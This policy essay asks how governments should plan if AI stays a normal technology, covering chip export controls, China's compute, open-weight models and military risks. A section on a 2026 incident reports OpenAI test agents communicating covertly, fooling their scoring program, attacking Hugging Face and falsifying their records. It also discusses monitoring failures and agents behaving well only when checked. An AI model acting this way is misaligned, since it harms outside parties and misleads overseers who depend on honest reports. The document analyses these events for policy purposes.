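Nvidia kept redesigning its chips to stay within the limits. It sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals but had slower links between chips, until the United States banned those too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a great deal of memory bandwidth but only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the H200, a better chip of the same generation. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the H20 was better than the H100 at answering users' requests. Regulators who were mainly worried about training had let through a chip well suited to deployment, which is the use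 that matters most if AI stays normal.

The Trump administration later loosened the rules. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, then replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. It also limits shipments of each product to China to half the volume shipped to American customers.

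In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then Beijing was also holding back imports. Chinese regulators let the first chips in during August but required each company to keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

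Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip cost about $30,000, Nvidia sold about 80,000 that quarter.

The controls also had a large gap, because a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy at home. The bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule in November to close it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more compute than roughly 760 H100s provide. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

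### What the controls did to China

ChinaTalk tried to count every source of compute that Chinese companies could use, in units of one Nvidia H100:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's compute, but it could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese models need, came to nearly the same number. If the table is right, smuggling and foreign rental supplied about half of China's compute, so the controls on finished chips leaked badly.

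Smuggling may be larger still. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, as much as about a million H100s, ended up in China. They sell supply-chain data and keep some of their sources private, but public trade records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

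The controls on manufacturing have held up better. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100s, against Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects those stocks to run out this year. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei might make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia until 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would make only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

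CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached similar percentages in late 2025 while assuming Huawei would make more chips than Epoch AI now expects. Those shares are small, but the total is growing fast, and Huawei's output in 2026 alone would nearly match everything Chinese firms had made before. China's own supply is therefore growing quickly, even though China is falling behind Nvidia.

The controls' effect on Chinese models is harder to find. The Asia Society estimates that the gap with American models narrowed sharply while the controls tightened. Prices do not suggest a severe chip shortage either. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji 2026) lists the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at about $1.71 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $11.25. But low prices can also come from smaller models and thin margins. The controls may have made Chinese AI cheaper in the end, because researchers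 short of chips have a reason to find efficient methods.

Meanwhile Nvidia has lost ground in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Beijing pushed data centres to buy them. Brookings' *Ball game's over* notes that Huawei returned in 2023 with a phone built around a Chinese-made processor, after the United States had cut it off from American chips. Critics such as Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society's essay and spent decades in the technology business in China, conclude that the controls created the competition they were supposed to prevent.

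This is partly right, but China was already spending heavily on a domestic chip industry before 2022, and its regulators kept rationing American chips after the United States had agreed to sell them. Nvidia would probably have lost some of its market share without any American controls.

### Whether compute still matters for a slow technology

In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes the AGI argument for export controls as a bet that AGI is close. He argues that the lost exports and Chinese retaliation would be trivial if AGI is close, but that much of the reason for the policy disappears if it isn't.

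CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but treats these totals as secondary to whether China could gather enough chips in one place. That priority is right if a single training run might decide the competition. If AI stays a normal technology, the totals matter more, because thousands of firms have to share the chips.

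David Feith, a former White House official, gives a reason for controls that holds even without AGI, which is that deploying AI also takes compute. The strength of this reason depends on how much people use AI.

On one day in early 2025, according to DeepSeek, about 1,800 H800 chips handled some 776 billion tokens for its users, or roughly 430 million tokens per chip. At that rate, the 30 trillion tokens a day that China was using by mid-2025 would have needed only about 70,000 chips, under 3 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. If 100 million Chinese office workers each had agents using 10 million tokens a day, which is not much for a programmer who keeps several agents busy, China would need about 2.3 million chips. That is more than it has at home and more than four-fifths of its total including foreign rentals. Training models would take additional chips.

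Larger models would raise these numbers, and better chips and software would lower them. Either way, chip controls barely slow a country whose workers use chatbots occasionally, but could slow one whose firms hand large amounts of work to agents. If AI stays a normal technology, the controls therefore gain value late, once firms have reorganised. A government that wants them for this reason should expect little effect on Chinese adoption today.

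Opponents also appeal to history. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) borrows Ding's example of Britain, which tried to stop its skilled steam engineers from emigrating but largely failed, and industry spread anyway. However, an engineer can carry know-how abroad in his head, while the most advanced chip-making machines weigh well over a hundred tonnes and depend on their maker for parts and service. Britain's failure is therefore better evidence about controls on AI models and methods than about controls on these machines.

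On this evidence, the controls on machines and memory look worth keeping even if AGI never comes, since they have limited Chinese production and are hard to evade. The case for withholding finished chips is less clear. Selling them earns money and keeps Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software. But nine allowances of 100,000 H200s each would provide as much compute as all the chips Huawei is likely to make this year, so unrestricted sales would quickly undo much of what the manufacturing controls achieve.

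### Open-weight models and users abroad

Publishing a frontier model's weights is one of the cheapest ways to spread AI if it stays a normal technology, but if AGI were near, publishing them would irreversibly give every rival the model.

Chinese companies have gained most from this so far. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga 2026) reports that developers have built more than 150,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. Masoud cites a RAND study that found that Chinese models' share of global language model use rose from about 3 to 13 per cent after DeepSeek released R1, mostly in developing countries and countries close to China.

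It is less clear whether this gives China power. In Uganda, the developers of Sunflower, a model for local languages, built it on Qwen and then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train, but it needed less compute to run, fitted on phones and could handle speech, which matters where many people read poorly. Munga concludes that African developers choose Chinese models more for what they offer than because they are Chinese, and that a better American product could win them back.

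The supplier's government has little leverage over users who can switch this easily. Masoud expects more lasting influence from the contracts around the models, because China often sells data centres, telecom networks, training and loans as one package. A country may keep a network and its supplier for decades, while it can replace a model in months. Exporting whole systems is therefore more likely to bring influence than publishing models, though it costs far more and customers may resent the dependence.

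### The American and Chinese strategies

Much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suits a technology that spreads slowly, despite its title, "Winning the Race". The plan identifies slow adoption, especially in large and established organisations, as the main bottleneck. It proposes relaxed rules for trying out AI in regulated industries, training for workers and support for open-weight models, alongside tighter enforcement of chip controls.

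They also want to export the "full AI technology stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications. An executive order that same month told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer such packages, with help from federal lenders. Masoud wants the US International Development Finance Corporation, which had about $43.4 billion committed in 2025, to pay for data centres and power supplies in countries that private lenders consider too risky.

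The November chip rule makes these exports harder. It restricts remote access and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but largely exempts sales to American-headquartered companies there. A Brazilian data-centre company therefore needs a licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Brazil can usually import without one. According to Nanos and colleagues, banks have paused loans for data centres with Chinese tenants, and Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told Southeast Asian customers that they cannot deliver servers already on order. The rule may well reduce smuggling, but governments in these countries have also learned that American supply can stop within weeks.

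The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the country's main domestic AI programme, AI Plus, in August 2025. It aims for more than 70 per cent use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, in areas including industry, science, consumer services and government. The government also promotes open-weight models abroad, and in 2024 it announced a programme to share models and expertise with developing countries.

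China has begun to restrict exports too. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps, and they would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. As drafted, the rules would let Chinese companies keep winning foreign users with cheap models while the state guards some of the methods behind them.

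The American and Chinese governments both promote AI adoption and restrict what rivals can get. They differ mainly in their resources. American companies have the compute and the capital, which makes frontier models and chip controls natural tools for Washington. Chinese companies have fewer chips but large factories and cheap models, and their government can set targets for nearly every ministry and province.

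### The choices of a middle power

Most states cannot copy either strategy, but one option is to become independent. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring independence by the shares of a country's AI computing power and frontier models that come from its own resources. A country that uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, runs 20,000 of them at home and builds no frontier model would score 0.2 on compute and zero on models. It could raise its compute score by filling a domestic data centre with American chips, but it would still need American licences to replace them.

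In *The Great AI Game*, a study that the Austrian Institute for International Affairs produced with Austria's defence ministry, Späth (2026) considers full independence in AI implausible for any state except the United States and China. Nearly every stage of production has a few dominant firms. He thinks other states can only choose between kinds of "managed dependency". He adds that these states can get capable AI without building it, because open-weight models keep catching up with the frontier within months.

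He also argues that the contest is winner-takes-all for the two great powers. That fits badly with his evidence, because if open models erase a lead within months, they erase an American or Chinese lead too. His conclusion about middle powers is better supported, at least as long as companies keep publishing strong models.

A few countries can bargain instead. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most high-bandwidth memory, the component Huawei is shortest of. Farrell describes such leverage working in 2025, when the United States softened its threats because China controlled the supply of rare earths, metals that American industry could not quickly get elsewhere.

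A middle power has less freedom to use a chokepoint than China does. American law covers many foreign-made products that rely on American technology, so the Netherlands and South Korea do not decide alone who can buy their products. Leverage also fades as buyers find substitutes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. A government that holds a chokepoint should trade it early for something lasting, such as guaranteed access to chips and models.

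For all other countries, the best choice if AI stays normal is to adopt foreign AI quickly. Singapore and Denmark, which don't build frontier models, already use AI more widely than most larger countries. This leaves them dependent on foreign suppliers, but a government can limit the risk by using at least two suppliers and keeping an open-weight model running on its own servers. That backup would be weaker than the best commercial model, but it would keep tax offices and hospitals working through a dispute. If AGI arrived soon, the same country would have little say over it, and no affordable policy would have changed that.

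### Signs that a strategy has gone wrong

A country could meet an AI adoption target even if few of its firms had changed how they work. Under AI Plus, for example, an official might report the 2027 goal as met if 70 per cent of people own a phone with an AI assistant. Auditors could guard against this by asking a random sample of firms which tasks they now do differently.

Unused data centres are easier to spot. Chinese local governments rushed to build them without realistic estimates of demand or power supply, and many reportedly stood idle. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, as Osaji describes it, gives the central government more control over where they are built, while a national network lets companies rent idle capacity elsewhere. Because most of a data centre's costs are fixed, one running at 20 per cent of capacity costs nearly five times as much per useful hour as a full one. Governments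 that subsidise data centres should therefore publish how much of their capacity is used, and treat an operator's refusal to share that figure as a warning.

Relying on one supplier often looks efficient until the supply stops. The Pentagon learned this with Claude, but it could turn to several other American companies. Some data-centre operators in Southeast Asia had relied on both American chips and Chinese tenants, and after the November rule they were reportedly trying to sell their chips. A finance ministry can test for this weakness cheaply by asking each agency to run for one day without its main AI supplier.

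## How safety priorities change

As more hospitals, banks and army units use AI, its failures can hurt more of them, so a government that bets on adoption also has to decide which dangers to prepare for. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor analyse accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. People who expect superintelligence soon worry about the same four risks but would spend money on different defences.

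| Risk | First priority if AI stays normal | First priority if superintelligence is near | What the difference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Rules and liability in each industry | Preventing a single loss of control that nobody can undo | Whether people can learn from small accidents first |
| Arms races | Regulating industries that deploy AI carelessly | Agreement among leading companies and states to slow down | Whether the dangerous race is to use AI or to build it |
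| Misuse | Protecting likely targets | Keeping the most capable models from attackers | Whether defenders can keep up |
| Misalignment | Limiting and monitoring what AI systems can do | Giving AI systems the right goals | Whether people can still control a system more capable than they are |

### Why the priorities differ

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI accidents to be like those of other machines, so they hold the companies that build and deploy AI responsible for preventing them. This approach works well where a failure is visible and the company pays for it. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding it about a year later. The approach works badly for social media, where harm builds up slowly and falls mostly on people outside the company. If superintelligence is near,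 the first serious accident could also be the worst, and nobody would have time to learn from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that arms races happen within particular industries and that those industries' regulators should stop them. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but they didn't race to build nuclear power stations, because an accident would hurt their own citizens and public opposition was strong. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no careless rush to adopt AI. But their analysis left out military AI, and the Pentagon now reviews commanders whose exercises don't include it. People who expect superintelligence worry more about the race to build models, which is why Amodei wants companies, and eventually states, to slow down together.

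Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, because the model seldom has enough information about who is asking. For example, an accountant and a fraudster might both ask for a polite e-mail about an unpaid invoice. The recipient's spam filter and bank have more context, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse there.

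*AI as Normal Technology* treats misalignment as an engineering problem that organisations can manage by trying new systems on low-stakes work first, restricting what those systems can reach, and monitoring them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough without alignment, and objects to giving a risk low priority just because it is speculative. Its concern is that a system might behave well on small tasks only because it expects people to check them. Until July 2026, much of this argument was about hypothetical systems.

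### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the models had weaker safeguards than usual because OpenAI believed it had isolated them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices piecing together what followed for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

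Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had faulty test tasks that were impossible to complete, so they worked together to fool the scoring program. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Some agents also falsified parts of their own records, always on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators assessed.

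Wijk and colleagues describe several limits to their investigation. They concentrated on a single week, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. The transcripts were so long that they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to do much of the reading. They took no payment, but they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

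OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which had by then contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Monitoring that misses hundreds of agents attacking another company would probably miss a single careful agent.

People who worry about misalignment consider the attack a warning. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called it a turning point because AI had conceived, designed and carried out a cyberattack for the first time. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* notes that under OpenAI's safety framework, the company would halt development of a model that reached a "critical" level of hacking ability until it had suitable safeguards. Some safety experts thought the attack showed that level of ability, but OpenAI did not answer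 when Platformer asked whether it agreed.

Many security specialists saw ordinary negligence instead. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, accused OpenAI of presenting a failure of precautions as proof of its models' capabilities. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, attacks a popular retelling in which the agents form secret civilisations. He agrees with Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, that this language misleads people even though the agents did do unexpectedly bad things.

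Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack, but that controlling more capable agents will require companies to invest in better methods. They would spend additional money on control rather than alignment.

Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why 700 of them joined an attack that, as their own reasoning shows, they recognised was outside their assigned tasks. Misalignment does not explain why OpenAI failed to notice. A planner who accepts only one of these explanations will leave out the precautions needed against the other problem.

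Both camps want much the same precautions for now. They want companies to keep agents in properly isolated environments and monitor what they do, and they want outsiders to test the models. METR, which in May documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, also wants companies to log every such case and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder, those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the law should make AI companies clearly liable for what their agents do.

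If a company takes all these precautions and its agents still misbehave, Kapoor and Narayanan would improve the controls, while many people who fear superintelligence would stop building more capable models.

### The case for resilience

A US policy intended to keep hacking abilities from attackers also kept them from a victim, Hugging Face. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made companies limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face could not use the best American models to defend itself, so it used Chinese open-weight models instead.

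Kapoor and Narayanan had already warned against relying on such policies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they compare non-proliferation, which aims to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, with resilience, which makes harm easier to withstand and repair, whoever causes it.

Some argue that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint. It was partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but enforcement still took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and other states can match the best models within months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and eventually decide which models companies could sell and which research they could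 publish. Even with these controls, a cheaper way of training models could let the capability spread.

The American government tried something similar with encryption. It imposed export controls on the software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

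Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of resilience is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has outperformed people at this for years, and anyone, including attackers, can download it. But defenders gained more because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for similar testing with AI in schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies. To guard against biological attacks, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps in both.

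They also explain that governments rarely do this because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. They accept some restrictions. They call chip controls a modest measure, and they think that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

A country that competes by adopting AI has a further reason to invest in resilience. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, argue that the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. A state whose hospitals and banks can recover quickly from attacks can connect more of them to AI at acceptable risk.

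### Whether defenders can keep up

The normal-technology thesis is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. Slow adoption delays the economic effects of AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They admit that attackers had a large advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Thompson thinks AI justifies stronger government action because its dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers.

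Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and criminals get an equally capable open-weight model eight months later. The software's maker repairs the flaws within a month, but a hospital does not finish testing and installing the repair until 18 months after the new model appears. The criminals can attack the hospital for ten months. If the hospital finished in nine months instead, they would have one month. Extending the head start from eight months to twelve would still leave them six.

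In this example, resilience helps more than delay does, but it also depends on the delay. If criminals got the model on the first day, even the faster hospital would be exposed for nine months. The delay is also useful only if defenders can use the model in the meantime, which Hugging Face could not do. When a government restricts a model, it should therefore say which defenders will get it and how soon.

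Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because vaccinating billions of people takes much longer than patching software. In 2020, regulators first authorised a fully tested coronavirus vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, but the virus had spread around the world within three. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI only lowers the information barrier, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. That is a good reason to screen DNA orders, but screening fails if one supplier skips it, and a state with its own laboratories may not need a supplier. A single outbreak can also spread everywhere, while an attack on one hospital's computers does limited damage. The case for withholding capabilities is therefore much stronger in biology than in cybersecurity, even if AI stays a normal technology.

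### Parity between great powers and spread to everyone else

Mallaby takes a different view of non-proliferation because he separates war between superpowers from attacks by criminals, terrorists and rogue states. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that mutual deterrence contained the danger of superpower war during the Cold War, and that the only atomic bombs ever used in war fell while America had a monopoly. Rough parity in AI between America and China might therefore be stable. To keep nuclear weapons from spreading further, the nuclear powers set up inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and he wants an equivalent for AI.

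Mallaby is most worried about open-weight models. If China is eight to fifteen months behind, a Chinese company will soon have a model as good at hacking as Mythos and may publish it. When hackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to attack targets in Mexico, the two companies cut them off, but nobody can switch off a model that criminals have already downloaded. He would accept somewhat looser chip controls if China agreed to help prevent such models from spreading. Other countries with responsible safety institutes could get their own off-switches for the AI they use.

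*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI to nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies build it, and that it is hard to detect. Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked, which is often less clear for a cyberattack than for a missile.

Parity may also make states careless. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If two rivals are level, cutting testing slightly could decide which one leads, while a country that is years ahead can wait without losing its lead. Parity could therefore make an accident more likely while making deliberate war less likely.

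Another objection is that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other, as Boudreaux and colleagues argue in work that Hatz summarises. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan for international control because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. This partly supports Mallaby, since it suggests China will not sign anything that locks in an American lead. But Boudreaux and colleagues also think agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance in AI would be.

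Kapoor and Narayanan would say that a regime to stop AI models from spreading cannot last because models are too easy to copy. Mallaby answers that companies train the best ones in huge data centres that inspectors can see. That is true of training, but a thief needs far less equipment to run a stolen model, so inspectors would find it harder to detect.

One part of his proposal would be easy to verify. Anyone can see whether a company has published a model, so China could not secretly break a promise to test its most dangerous models before publication and withhold those that failed. A promise to guard unpublished models against theft would be much harder to check. A government that wants to try non-proliferation without a large inspection agency could start with the promise about publication.

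### Military dangers that need no AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor now count military AI among the specific risks that need investment. Four of the dangers don't require better AI than armed forces already have.

In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew, and ten days later another shot down an American fighter. A Pentagon advisory board found that Patriot ran largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. More training does not necessarily cure excessive trust. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled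 off among those who knew most. An army that gives everyone a short course could leave its soldiers knowing just enough about AI to rely on it too much.

The main American rule, a Pentagon directive last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot or set a minimum time for checking a target. The directive does not cover most large strikes that use Maven, because people choose the targets and Maven only recommends them.

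Rivalry can also lead states to use equipment before it is ready. In April 1967 the Soviet Union, trying to regain the lead in the space race, launched Vladimir Komarov in the first crewed Soyuz spacecraft, although three uncrewed tests had all gone wrong. The parachute failed and Komarov died. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that the AI race could weaken the thresholds that decide how much risk a military system may carry. Those thresholds go back to methods that American nuclear researchers devised during the Cold War.

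American law requires realistic testing before a major weapons programme enters full production. Congress had ships and aircraft in mind, and the rule is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. In 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office by roughly half, and the new board that can waive rules slowing AI delivery puts further pressure on testing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, spending more on safety can increase the total risk, because states feel confident enough to deploy less mature systems sooner.

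Automated systems on opposite sides could escalate a small incident faster than people can respond. Something like this happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Prices in one of the main markets began to recover after an automatic five-second pause, but rival armed forces have no exchange that can pause them.

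The evidence from language models is more speculative. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These results are a reason to test military planning tools for escalation, but they are not a forecast, because the models date from 2023 and no government lets a chatbot run its foreign policy. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies may be more useful. It required ships to keep clear of one another and signal their intentions, and states could write similar rules for drones.

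AI could also mislead people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov might have found it harder to doubt an AI system that combined several sources and gave a plausible explanation. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement is not legally binding and does not cover warning systems.

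More than fifty countries have also endorsed a 2023 American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. China has not, and the declaration has no means of enforcement.

### What governments did in 2026

The United States moved haphazardly towards checking models before companies release them. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see the best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in all but name. Mallaby complained that officials had acted against Anthropic but not against OpenAI, which also had a powerful hacking model. He wants a federal agency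 to test every frontier model before release, as regulators do with medicines.

Under the voluntary framework, 30 days would be enough for the software maker in the hospital example to repair its product if the government told it about the flaw, but that time would do little for the hospital. Early access is therefore valuable only if officials pass on what they learn, and in early November the administration was still refusing to publish details of the framework, according to The Information.

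Europe tried to reach a wider agreement. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Both promises match what the two camps wanted after the Hugging Face attack.

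Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in May and were due to discuss AI security at the White House on 24 September. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, expected Xi to refuse any request to slow down. According to Rapley, the Chinese authorities see AI that escapes human control mainly as an American problem, because their own companies do not seem close to building AI that improves itself. They think the United States is free to slow its own companies. But Beijing worries about cyberattacks, malicious use, and threats to political and social stability.

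The American and Chinese governments are therefore more likely to agree on criminal use of AI than on superintelligence. China has not yet moved to restrict open-weight models. The export controls it drafted in October exempt technology already public through open-source releases. Mallaby found little interest in doing so in the United States either. A senior official he met in June seemed not to understand the danger of such models spreading.

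Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz summarises, suggests that cooperation could begin with measures that require relatively little trust. The more complex the safety technology, the more each side had to reveal about its own weapons, and the more trust it needed. Joint inspections of AI laboratories would require much more trust than a telephone call to warn that a dangerous model has been stolen or that agents have escaped from a test.

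## How to test the assumption and plan for its being wrong

A government that accepts the normal-but-decisive assumption can be wrong in two ways. AI could turn out to be transformative, or it could stay normal and help every country about equally. The first error could do far more harm, and most of the evidence AI researchers have published since October 2026 is relevant to it.

### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

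Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the American government, published a planning scheme in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that confident advice about AI usually depends on unstated answers to three questions. Will AI progress towards superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it reaches limits for a while and stays much better at some tasks than at others? Can rivals copy breakthroughs easily? Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using and imitating what others invent? Two answers to each question make eight worlds:

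| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to copy | One: an arms race for the frontier | Two: America alone at the top |
| Superintelligence, easy to copy | Three: proliferation to everyone | Four: a brief American lead |
| Bounded AI, hard to copy | Five: a grinding innovation race | Six: a comfortable American lead |
| Bounded AI, easy to copy | Seven: a race to spread AI | Eight: AI like many past technologies |

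A planner who assumes AI stays normal is choosing among Worlds Five to Eight. In World Five, Sullivan and Feldman would fund research steadily but below emergency levels, and back robotics and advanced manufacturing for the long term. They would push American industry and the armed forces to adopt AI, and keep export controls unless they stopped American firms from selling abroad. They would worry less about losing control of AI than about people misusing it.

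In World Six, the United States has time because China has mostly stopped competing to build the best models and is turning American breakthroughs into cheap products. Washington could then concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains widely at home. It would let partners use American models, data and infrastructure but keep the critical parts in the United States, and would put the safety of the systems it exports ahead of how fast they spread.

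In World Seven, nobody can keep a breakthrough to themselves for long, and investors put too little money into research that others will copy. Spreading American systems abroad becomes a central task of foreign policy, supported by public loans for data centres and networks. Secrecy achieves little, so Sullivan and Feldman suggest publishing or widely licensing safe versions of important models. Export controls also lose value and might hold back the United States.

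World Eight most resembles the history of electricity and computing. If China is not racing to the frontier, governments have less reason to fund frontier models, and private investment depends on the revenue that companies expect from customers. The contest would be like the one over 5G mobile networks, in which states competed to supply the equipment that other countries would rely on for years.

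If AI is bounded, today's world is probably somewhere between Seven and Eight. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and China's AI Plus programme promotes adoption. But the machines that make advanced chips remain very hard to copy, so China could catch up on models and still lack the chips to use them widely.

### What the scheme leaves out

None of the three questions covers how fast a country adopts AI at home. Sullivan and Feldman recommend faster adoption in some worlds, but they treat it as something Washington can choose to do, and they use "diffusion" mainly for the spread of AI systems abroad. In the two-lag model, a country can lead at the frontier and still be behind in practice if its firms take a year longer than its rival's to put new AI to use. In World Seven, that country might export many models while its own hospitals and factories fell behind.

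Adding a fourth question, on whether the United States adopts AI faster or slower than China, would double the number of worlds to sixteen. That is too many for most ministries to plan for, but a planner who already assumes bounded AI can drop the first question and return to eight.

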